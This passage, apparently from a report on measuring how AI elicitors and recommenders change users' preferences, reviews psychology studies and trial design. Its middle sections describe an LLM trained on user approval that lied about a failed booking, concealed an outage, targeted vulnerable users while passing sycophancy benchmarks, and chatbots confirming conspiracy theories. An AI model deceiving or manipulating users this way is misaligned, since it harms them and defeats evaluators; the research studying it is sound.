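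Adding a control group did not always solve the problem. In a common version of the experiment, people choose between the items they ranked 7th and 9th out of 15. On average, about a quarter choose the one they ranked lower. Researchers often excluded these people, then compared the rest with a control group that had not made the choice and had nobody excluded. The excluded people were the most likely to reverse the ranking the second time, so leaving them out produced a spread between the two items. The survey of the 73 remaining users is biased for a similar reason.

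Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved apart, and did so more for difficult choices than for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Chen and Risen found the same effect in real people who rated the items twice before choosing. Between the first and second ratings, the items they later chose had already risen relative to the items they later rejected.

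Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a particular case. The experiment that put the choice last does not depend on the theorem.

That experiment also lets researchers measure the real effect by subtracting the spread that appears when the choice comes last from the spread when it comes between the ratings. Chen and Risen found no difference in their first study and a marginal one (p = 0.06) in a second, where they made the choice more important. Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from designs that deal with the problem and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of the conventional studies had estimated 0.61.

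One of the four results came from a *blind choice*, in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations. The screen had shown only nonsense letters, for two milliseconds, so their choices could not reflect existing preferences. People still came to prefer the destination they thought they had picked. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports a blind-choice test with landscape pictures that found no change among 44 people (p = 0.62), but a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

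On this evidence, choosing something probably makes people like it slightly more, so delayed endorsement ratings are likely to be a little too high for every elicitor. The statistical problem is more serious for an evaluator. Comparing rating changes between users who accepted a recommendation and users who declined it repeats the mistake of the free-choice studies. It is safer to compare everyone randomly assigned to one elicitor with everyone randomly assigned to another, whether or not they accepted its recommendations.

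### Endorsing a choice that someone else made

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used a card trick to avoid the statistical problem. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

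Participants detected at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. In the other cases, they accepted a choice they had not made. When they chose again from the same pairs later in the session, they picked their original face 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, they picked it 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. At the end, participants rated the faces one at a time, and gave the rejected faces an average of 5.2 out of 10 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise. The swaps were assigned at random, so existing tastes cannot explain these differences.

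A wrong flight is harder to overlook than a swapped photograph of a stranger, which people have little reason to care about. But Johansson and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which the same kind of trick changed people's stated moral judgements, and their voting intentions a week before a national election. So when an evaluator asks users to justify a recommendation, a fluent answer doesn't prove that they would have wanted it anyway.

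Whether delayed endorsement can expose a change of this kind depends on how long it lasts, and the studies disagree:

- **Minutes.** *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments. In one, the spread in people's ratings of books held steady for 30 minutes. In the other, about jobs, people showed regret after 4 minutes and rated the rejected job higher. They favoured the chosen job after 15 minutes, and after 90 minutes the change had gone.
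- **One week.** The main experiment in *When Flexibility Is Stable* found that changes in people's preferences between smells were still present a week after they chose.
- **Two weeks.** *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face-swapping experiment in Singapore and found no remaining difference in attractiveness ratings after two weeks.
- **Three years.** Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a change that lasted this long. Izuma and Murayama doubt the evidence, because the comparison used choices that people made three years apart, which may have been noisy to different degrees. The report also gives no significant difference from the control condition at the later date.

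An evaluator who surveyed people only once after the job choices could have reported regret, satisfaction or no change, depending on the minute of the survey. None of these studies gives a value of r for a product, and a persuasive assistant that talks to someone for weeks may have a more lasting effect than a single choice between photographs. The evaluator therefore has to estimate r by surveying the same users on several dates.

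### Training on immediate approval

Developers can also train models on approval, and most of the approval chatbots collect is immediate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what such training can produce in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

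In one setting, the user asks for a restaurant booking and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, and during training the model learned to say that it had booked the table. Immediate ratings reward this lie, but users surveyed after the date of the booking would know that the table was never booked.

Williams and colleagues then had another model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The trained model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from making them. One simulated user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about the subtitles. The booking system was down, but the model didn't mention this and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying. Asking users later whether they endorse the result is much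 less effective at detecting this tactic. A user who stayed at home doesn't know that the system was down or what the festival would have been like, and may well approve of having saved the money.

In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model could see notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. After training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

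If all of those exploitable users later regretted the conversation, overall endorsement would fall by only two percentage points, which is well within sampling error for a survey of 100 people. Evaluators should therefore report endorsement separately for groups likely to be vulnerable, and read the worst individual cases.

The experiment shows that training on approval can create this behaviour, but not how often real products develop it. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and the notes made the exploitable ones fairly easy to spot. The model had slightly more trouble distinguishing exploitable users from the others in some follow-up tests with less obvious cues, where half of the users were exploitable.

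### Feedback after the outcome

One response is to collect the feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training on immediate feedback with *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. In the shopping version, a simulated customer needs a feature such as 8K resolution and relies on the assistant to say which televisions have it. The customer buys a television and finds out whether it has the feature before rating the service.

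In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate different quantities:

Foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · U(s; θ)

Hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · U(s; θ)

In both lines, s is a possible state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and U is the value of the user's decision in that state. In the first line, b is what the user believes after the conversation has left them in state of mind z. The assistant can raise the value of this line by making the user too optimistic. In the second line, P comes from a simulator that has not seen the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about the product. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

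In the simulated shop, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction ratings while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, and buying nothing scored 0.

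| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants would seem equally good from the first row alone, but they differ by more than a point in the second. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the real value of the decision.

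Participants saw the outcome within the same session, so the study shows the effect of learning the outcome, not of time passing. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they wouldn't have known to criticize an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase, as with the festival pass. The researchers also told participants what they needed from a television, so an assistant could mislead them about the product but had no opportunity to change what they wanted.

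That last limit matters most for preference elicitation. θ is the same in both formulas, so the argument for hindsight assumes that the conversation doesn't change it. Hindsight removes the reward for creating false expectations about an option, but an assistant can still be rewarded for changing the standard by which people judge it. If the assistant turns A-users into B-users and then gives them B, the simulated outcome shows them a product they like, and they give good feedback.

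Waiting for real feedback instead of simulating it has a similar problem, because training on delayed endorsement would favour influence that lasts over influence that wears off.

### Regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used a language model to flag conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

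Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This would worry a developer who trains on immediate approval, but it is only a correlation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

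The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which developers use during training to predict people's judgements. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, then used the preference model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither shared the bias in the raw ratings nor corrected for it.

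In some cases of actual harm, users later rejected the result. They had sent messages drafted by the chatbot to partners, former partners or relatives, and then came back upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and said that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations with signs of this harm had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Still, these users had seen the consequences and could recognise that the message was not what they would have written.

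By contrast, most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them and did not express regret. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed. These users' conversations also had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A later survey would probably record many of them as satisfied. They are closer to the steered users who never revert, although the chatbot had changed or reinforced their beliefs and not necessarily their preferences.

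The study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues note that people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound. A company that relies on returning users for delayed feedback has the same problem, and also needs to contact people who stopped using the product.

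## Comparing users with a control group

A follow-up survey shows what people want after using the elicitor, but not what they would have wanted without it. A control group that doesn't use the elicitor provides an estimate of this. If the two groups' preferences later differ by more than chance would explain, the elicitor probably caused the difference.

### Designing the trial

The evaluator randomly assigns users to either the elicitor or a control group before any of them has seen the elicitor. If users chose for themselves, the groups would differ from the start. People who ask an assistant to help them pick a flight are probably less decided than people who book one on their own, so more of them would have changed their minds even without its help. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including on traits nobody thought to measure.

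Studies can easily fail to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. In two lab studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people talked about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or another participant. If no human partner was free within three minutes, the software moved the person to the chatbot. This happened before people learned who their partner would be, so it probably did little harm, but the groups were no longer strictly random.

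Both groups answer the same independent survey on the same day. Ideally, the elicitor should not be able to tell which of its users are in the trial. Otherwise it, or its developer, could treat those users better than the rest.

Because shifts in opposite directions can leave an average unchanged, the evaluator should compare the whole distribution of answers. One simple measure is the *total variation distance*:

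D = ½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

Here p(k) and q(k) are the shares of the two groups that give answer k. D is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when the groups have no answers in common. Sampling error pushes D above zero even if the elicitor has no effect, so the evaluator should shuffle the group labels many times and check how large D gets by chance.

### What the control group gets instead

A trial measures influence relative to what the control group experiences. The simplest control is no system at all. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes close to this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with a model before making decisions about public policy, finance or health, while the control group used static information cards.

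Cards keep the control group from being less informed, but they also change what the trial can detect. In the worked example, suppose the control group learns from a card that A is not refundable, and the same 48 people become B-users as a result. Compared with that group, neither the informing nor the steering elicitor has any effect, even though the steering elicitor never mentioned refunds.

Recommenders need a different baseline, because a catalogue of a million songs has to appear in some order. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender to approximate an ideal in which users know about every item and can attend to all of them, so nobody else's selection shapes their tastes. But random selections still expose people to things they wouldn't otherwise have found, and a company might struggle to keep real users on such a system for long.

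The control group can be given a fixed questionnaire, which asks everyone the same questions in the same order. Because being asked about a preference can create or strengthen it, questioning both groups isolates the effect of letting the elicitor choose its own questions and wording. The comparison cannot reveal whether the questionnaire itself steers people toward particular preferences.

Developers often compare a new version with the previous one. Suppose that, in groups of 100 users, the previous version turns 42 of the 60 A-users into B-users and the new one turns 48. The trial would show a rise of six percentage points in B-users, although the new version's true effect, compared with no system, is 48 points. A series of small releases could move users a long way without any single trial showing a large shift.

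*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment whose conclusion depends on which baseline is used. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions, such as how much to invest in a fund or share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk first with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to talk first with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings.

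The more flattering chatbot left the two sides about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. But the ordinary chatbot had narrowed the gap by 0.22 compared with no chat, so the flattering one had no significant effect by that comparison. A developer who compared only the two chatbots could therefore correctly report that flattery increased polarisation, while a regulator who compared the flattering chatbot with no chat would be just as right to report no significant effect.

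Without an untreated group, it can also be unclear which group's preferences changed. In the lab studies of emotional support, 70.1% of people who had talked with a chatbot said they would choose AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The paper concludes that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But by its own counts, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI beforehand. The share choosing AI rose by about 2 points in the chatbot group and fell by about 17 in the other. Most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to talk with a sympathetic stranger after having done so once. The wording of the choice changed slightly between the two surveys, so this comparison is rough.

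### Separating the survey from the elicitor

An early survey records what people want before they use the elicitor, but it may also change them or alter how they respond to the elicitor. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a remedy in 1949, now called the *Solomon four-group design*. Only half of the users take the early survey. Researchers randomly choose who in each half gets the elicitor, and everyone takes the final survey.

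Suppose that, in the worked example, reading about B in the early survey turns 5 of the 60 A-users into B-users and makes the others firmer, so that the steering elicitor can convert only 25 more. Allowing for the errors that users make when they answer "A or B?", the final survey gives these results:

| Share answering "B" at the end | With the elicitor | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
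| Early survey | 72.0% | 57.0% | 15.0 points |
| No early survey | 82.8% | 54.0% | 28.8 points |

The bottom row gives the elicitor's effect on ordinary users, who never take an early survey. The survey's own effect is 57.0 − 54.0 = 3 points. Taking the survey also reduces the elicitor's effect by 13.8 points, from 28.8 to 15.0, so a trial that surveyed everyone beforehand would measure only about half of the effect on ordinary users.

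The evaluator can track individuals from start to finish only if they took the early survey. The design also needs people who did not take it, so that the evaluator can check whether the survey distorted the result.

### How many users the trial needs

In the original example, nobody changes without an elicitor, so 40% of the control group want B. Suppose the evaluator's survey asks "A or B?" and users make the same errors as before: 30% of A-users and 10% of B-users give the wrong answer. If b is the true share of B-users, then

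Share answering "B" = 0.3(1 − b) + 0.9b = 0.3 + 0.6b

Steering raises the share of users who truly prefer B from 40% to 88%, a change of 48 points. The share who answer "B" rises only from 54% to 82.8%, or 28.8 points, because survey errors shrink every difference to 0.6 of its true size. An evaluator who knows the error rates can divide 28.8 by 0.6 to recover the true change.

| Group | True share of B-users | Share answering "B" | Same answer before and after |
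|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 54.0% | 68% |
| Neutral | 40% | 54.0% | 68% |
| Steering | 88% | 82.8% | 56% |
| Sorting | 40% | 54.0% | 50% |
| Informing | 88% | 82.8% | 56% |

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

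where p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering "B" in the two groups. With 0.54 and 0.828, n is about 37, so fewer than 80 people are enough to detect the steering elicitor.

Detecting a subtler elicitor takes a far larger trial. If the elicitor changes only 10% of A-users, the true share of B-users rises to 46% and the share answering "B" to 57.6%. Detecting that difference of 3.6 points takes about 2,980 users per group, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of the difference. A trial with 37 per group would detect it only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would report a difference if there were none. Yet in a product with a million users and the same mix of A-users and B-users, the elicitor would have changed what 60,000 people want.

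Improving the questions often costs less than recruiting more users. If nobody answered wrongly, about 1,060 users per group would be enough to detect the subtle elicitor. Adjusting for each user's answer in an early survey helps less. With questions this noisy, the early answer predicts the later one poorly, so the adjustment reduces the number of users needed by only about 12%.

Detecting the difference between the new version (82.8%) and the previous one (79.2%) requires about 1,860 users per group. The Solomon design requires about 345 users in each of its four groups to detect that the early survey changed how people responded to the elicitor.

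An evaluator who finds no significant difference should report the range of effects that the trial can't rule out. With 37 users per group and identical results in both, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 23 points either way. After correcting for wrong answers, the true share of B-users could still have shifted by up to 38 points.

### Effects that cancel

The sorting elicitor matches the control group on both the true share of B-users and the share answering "B". The whole distributions are also identical, so neither adding users nor comparing distributions would reveal a difference. Final totals alone put only loose limits on how many people changed. If the number of B-users rises from 40 to 88, at least 48 people changed, and as many as 72 could have. If the number stays at 40, anywhere from 0 to 80 people could have changed, since every B-user might have become an A-user while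 the same number of A-users became B-users.

An evaluator who knows which trait the elicitor used to divide people can compare users with the control group within each resulting group. With the sorting elicitor, 30% of users in the larger group and 90% in the smaller one answer "B", compared with 54% of the control group in both cases. Detecting the difference takes about 63 people per arm in the larger group and 21 in the smaller. An evaluator who doesn't know the trait may have to test many. Testing 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the evaluator should name the important traits in advance and use a stricter threshold for the rest.

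The other approach is to follow individuals. With about 125 people per group, an evaluator could detect the difference between the control group's 68% consistency and the sorting elicitor's 50% without knowing about the birthdays. Detecting the plain steering elicitor this way would take about 275 people per group instead of 37, so it makes sense to report both comparisons.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot had opposite effects on two groups of people. It lowered the choices of people who were leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who were leaning down by 0.103. Leanings were close to evenly split in most of the tasks, so the average effect across everyone would have been close to zero. The researchers detected the effect because they had recorded which way each person was leaning before the chat.

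Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. An evaluator who tests only for influence in the expected direction could miss a large effect in the opposite direction.

### Users who talk, leave or change later

The calculations assume that the elicitor affects only its own users. But converted users may recommend B to friends in the control group, or a recommender may learn from their ratings and pass the shift on to everyone. If 12 of every 100 control users switch to B for such reasons, 61.2% of that group answer "B", and the estimated effect falls from 48 points to 36. Assigning whole households or towns together reduces the problem but costs power, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. The required number of users grows by a factor of

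1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,980 users per group become about 5,800.

Dropout can make a trial show a shift in preferences when none has occurred. Suppose an elicitor changes nobody's preferences but annoys A-users, and half of them leave before the final survey. Of the 70 people who remain, 40 want B, and about 64% answer "B". The trial then shows a shift of ten points.

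The 28-day ChatGPT trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* shows how serious a problem dropout can be. Participants were randomly assigned to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The table gives the share of each group who would choose an AI for personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
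| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

The differences between the personal or open group and the impersonal group remained significant after the researchers adjusted for people's starting choices. But the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and many of the others missed surveys or daily conversations. Among those 981, the groups already differed at the start by up to 11 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap if the groups were about equal in size, so different kinds of people probably dropped out of each group. Adjusting for starting choices can't fully correct for this, since people who were warming to AI may also have been more likely to stay in the study.

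Every group in that trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. The lack of change with impersonal conversations suggests that exposure alone had little effect, at least on this preference. The trial better supports the narrower claim that what people talk about with a chatbot affects whether they want to confide in one.

The comparison also ends once the developer gives the product to everyone, because no control group remains. The developer can extend it by keeping a *holdout*, a small random group that goes without the new system for longer, though its members may start using a rival product in the meantime.

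Finally, the survey can detect changes only in what it asks about. Asking users whether they prefer A or B would not reveal that they had become less willing to choose without an assistant. The ChatGPT trial found a shift in whom people want to confide in because its survey asked about that. An elicitor that has learned which questions the evaluator asks could leave those preferences alone and steer others. Evaluators should keep some questions secret and ask about related preferences, though no list of questions will cover everything.

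### Experiments on displayed ratings and persuasion

Some of the clearest experimental evidence comes from predicted star ratings, which are much simpler than a conversation. Recommenders often show users a prediction of how many stars they will give an item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly raised or lowered these predictions. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's ratings by about 0.35 stars. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people gave their rating immediately after watching or listening.

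Careless answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one set of experiments, people sampled songs and then named the price they would pay for them. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised that price by almost 20%. Still, Adomavicius and colleagues define the effect as a bias in stated preferences and list several possible mechanisms. For instance, some people may treat the prediction as evidence of what their rating ought to be. Little research has followed people for days or weeks, so the prediction may change only the answer they give at that moment and not their lasting tastes.

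Either way, the system appears more accurate than it is. If it predicts 4 stars for a film the user would have rated 3, the user rates the film about 3.35, so the recorded error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. If the developer then trains on those ratings, the bias enters the next set of predictions.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven ways to show predicted ratings. None removed the bias in users' later ratings, though graphics produced less bias than equivalent numbers. A list of recommended items without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on later ratings. Developers can therefore hide the predicted stars from a random group of users in a trial to measure accuracy more cleanly, with little downside.

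Conversation can influence people more when a system tries to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

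Those systems were meant to change minds, so the results indicate what is possible rather than what an ordinary elicitor does. But they suggest further arms for a trial, such as one that limits the elicitor to short messages. If the elicitor's effect disappears in that arm, the amount it tells people is probably part of the cause.

### Simulated users as subjects

Trials on people are slow, and a harmful system harms its participants. Simulation avoids both problems and lets the researcher see users' preferences directly. An early example is the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, which gives the recommender an incentive to move users towards predictable states. It represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users get more engagement from items close to their preferences. Users choose partly at random, but less so in some regions of the circle than in others. A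 recommender can get more engagement in those regions because users there choose more reliably.

The simulated users' preferences can also change. At each step, users trade off keeping their current preferences against adopting new ones that would lead to more engagement, given the content they expect to see. A recommender that changes those expectations therefore changes what users want.

Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that maximise engagement one step at a time with ones trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon. They scored each system's selections by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender. They also trained *penalized* versions to score highly on all three.

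| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under the random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system had the highest engagement of the four. But its selections had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences, and even lower value when judged by the preferences users would have had under the random recommender. The one-step system also pulled users' preferences towards one point, though less strongly, so a short horizon only reduced the problem.

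The penalized long-horizon system has the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained on that sum. Carroll and colleagues call its loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and a company might not accept that. They also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the simulation shows that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often it does in real recommenders.

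They then tried to predict the shifts from records of slates and choices, as a developer would have to do before releasing a system. Their fitted model of users ranked the two long-horizon systems correctly but understated the difference, estimating sums of 8.91 and 14.87 when the true values were 6.33 and 16.05. Such a forecast can help a developer decide which system to test on people first. But it depends on knowing roughly how users' choices reflect their preferences, and an elicitor may be changing that relationship.

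Carroll and colleagues' program sets each user's traits, so two recommenders can be compared fairly on the same users. Language models now often play the users instead, which can make the comparison unfair. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that two simulated users who start from the same description can turn into different people. The description might specify only a 30-year-old man, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the conversation, including what the tested system says. If a health coach talks in technical terms, the model may start playing a serious athlete, while if the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. A difference in satisfaction between the two users then partly reflects their different traits.

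In symbols, let L be the traits in the description, X the person's full set of traits, A the system they meet, and Y their response. A randomised trial and a simulation average over different populations:

Randomised trial: E[Y(a) | L] = Σ_X E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L)

Simulation: E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ_X E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L)

In the simulation, unlike in a trial, the mix of people can depend on the system they meet, even in traits they had before the conversation began. An evaluator of the steering elicitor couldn't tell a simulated user who had been talked into B from one whom the model had turned into someone who had always preferred B.

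Lin and colleagues check for this with *negative control outcomes*, facts about the user that the tested system could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. In the worked example, the evaluator might ask simulated users whether they bought B last year. If 20% of the control group and 50% of the elicitor's users say yes, the total variation distance is 0.30, and the elicitor appears to have changed last year's purchases, which is impossible.

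They applied the check to several models, using opinion surveys with leading statements and conversations in which an assistant praised or criticized a book or film. The simulated populations often differed substantially between conditions, though the size of the difference varied by model and setting. The smallest model drifted most in the survey but hardly at all in the conversations about films.

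Adding details to the description often reduced the drift, especially when they related to the topic of the test, but general facts such as income and education sometimes made it worse. Some models barely improved. Lin and colleagues recommend treating experiments on simulated users as observational by default.

The proposed remedy of adding detail to the simulated user's description creates another problem in a test of steering. The most relevant detail is what the user wants, but a simulated user who keeps to a written preference can't be steered. If the description leaves the preference open, the model simulating the user can invent one to suit the conversation. The evaluator would need to specify how firmly the user holds the preference and what could change it, which can only be learned from trials with people.

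## Deciding whether a detected change is acceptable

The informing and steering elicitors turn the same 48 people from A-users into B-users and then recommend B to everyone. If those changes last, the two systems get the same score on all four metrics. But the informing elicitor told people that A is not refundable, while the steering elicitor praised B and buried A. Most people would judge the two differently, and an evaluator who wants to do the same needs a criterion based on more than preference states and utilities.

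### Why the numbers may not settle it

Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with the same numbers. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to be more active. They then imagine a single system that serves either Bob or Diana at random. If it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any objective that uses only those numbers will be wrong for one of them.

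A critic could object that the description is incomplete because the ratings should reflect whatever makes Diana's case different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that anyone could collect such ratings in practice. Methods for learning preferences mix people's settled values with their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, so a system could plausibly learn similar ratings for both cases. The argument also assumes that Diana's case calls for a different verdict from Bob's. She may have good reason to want to be left in peace, and someone who thinks the trainer should respect that will judge the two cases alike.

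*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns moral judgements that shift over time, also concludes that an AI developer has to understand the mechanism behind a change before deciding whether the system should follow it. For instance, if people's later judgements come from deliberating over all the information in front of them, the developer has a reason to give them weight.

### Wishes about preference change

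People have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Someone else may dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have wishes about what they will want in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own learning and experience, but not changes that others engineer without their permission.

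Ashton and Franklin argue that only these wishes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They therefore criticise the random recommender used as a baseline in the 2022 simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. They think penalising a system for unnatural shifts in preference is promising, but a random baseline doesn't reflect whether the user wanted the shift. Random recipes would probably leave the mushroom-hater's tastes unchanged, so a recipe app that gradually led them to like mushrooms would be penalised for doing what they had hoped for.

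The framework of Carroll and colleagues can't represent such wishes directly, because its ratings apply to the system's actions, not to changes from one preference state to another. They suggest that a later version should let people rate the change itself, so that Bob's and Diana's ratings could differ.

Before anyone uses the elicitor, an evaluator can ask people which changes to their preferences they would accept. Suppose an independent survey does this in the worked example. Of the 48 people whose preferences later change, 45 say they would want to change if they learned an important fact about A, and 5 say they would accept a change caused by praise for B and a page that hides A. By these answers, the informing elicitor caused 3 unwelcome changes and the steering elicitor caused 43.

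An elicitor can game this criterion by changing users' meta-preferences first. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could do this and then change users' preferences with their apparent approval, and they say that nobody knows how easy this would be. Suppose the steering elicitor opens with friendly remarks about the pleasure of letting an expert guide your taste, and 30 more of the 48 come to accept its methods. A survey taken after those remarks would count only 13 unwelcome changes.

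Meta-preferences, which are people's wishes about their own preferences, may be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. If meta-preferences are normally this stable, evaluators can compare how much they shift among the elicitor's users and in the control group. If they shift much more among the users, the elicitor has probably shaped them. When people have used an assistant daily for years, there may be no earlier survey to compare with, and the evaluator would have to recruit new users.

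Ashton and Franklin also propose that a recommender predict how an item might change the user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. However, the developer writes the request, and users would surely agree more often to "May we help you discover new favourites?" than to "May we make you like B more?"

Survey answers about these wishes need care too. Franklin and colleagues point out that people often settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on circumstances and framing. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so the survey should ask how strongly people hold each one. Few people have a single wish that covers every kind of influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances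 a position and tries to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they worried about bias. The researchers coded answers by theme, so the other 82% did not necessarily welcome influence. Someone who wants to make their own decision might object to the steering elicitor and still be glad to hear about the refund terms.

### Approval by every version of the user

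Carroll and colleagues propose a test that needs no survey of wishes about change. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the user that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as having no system:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

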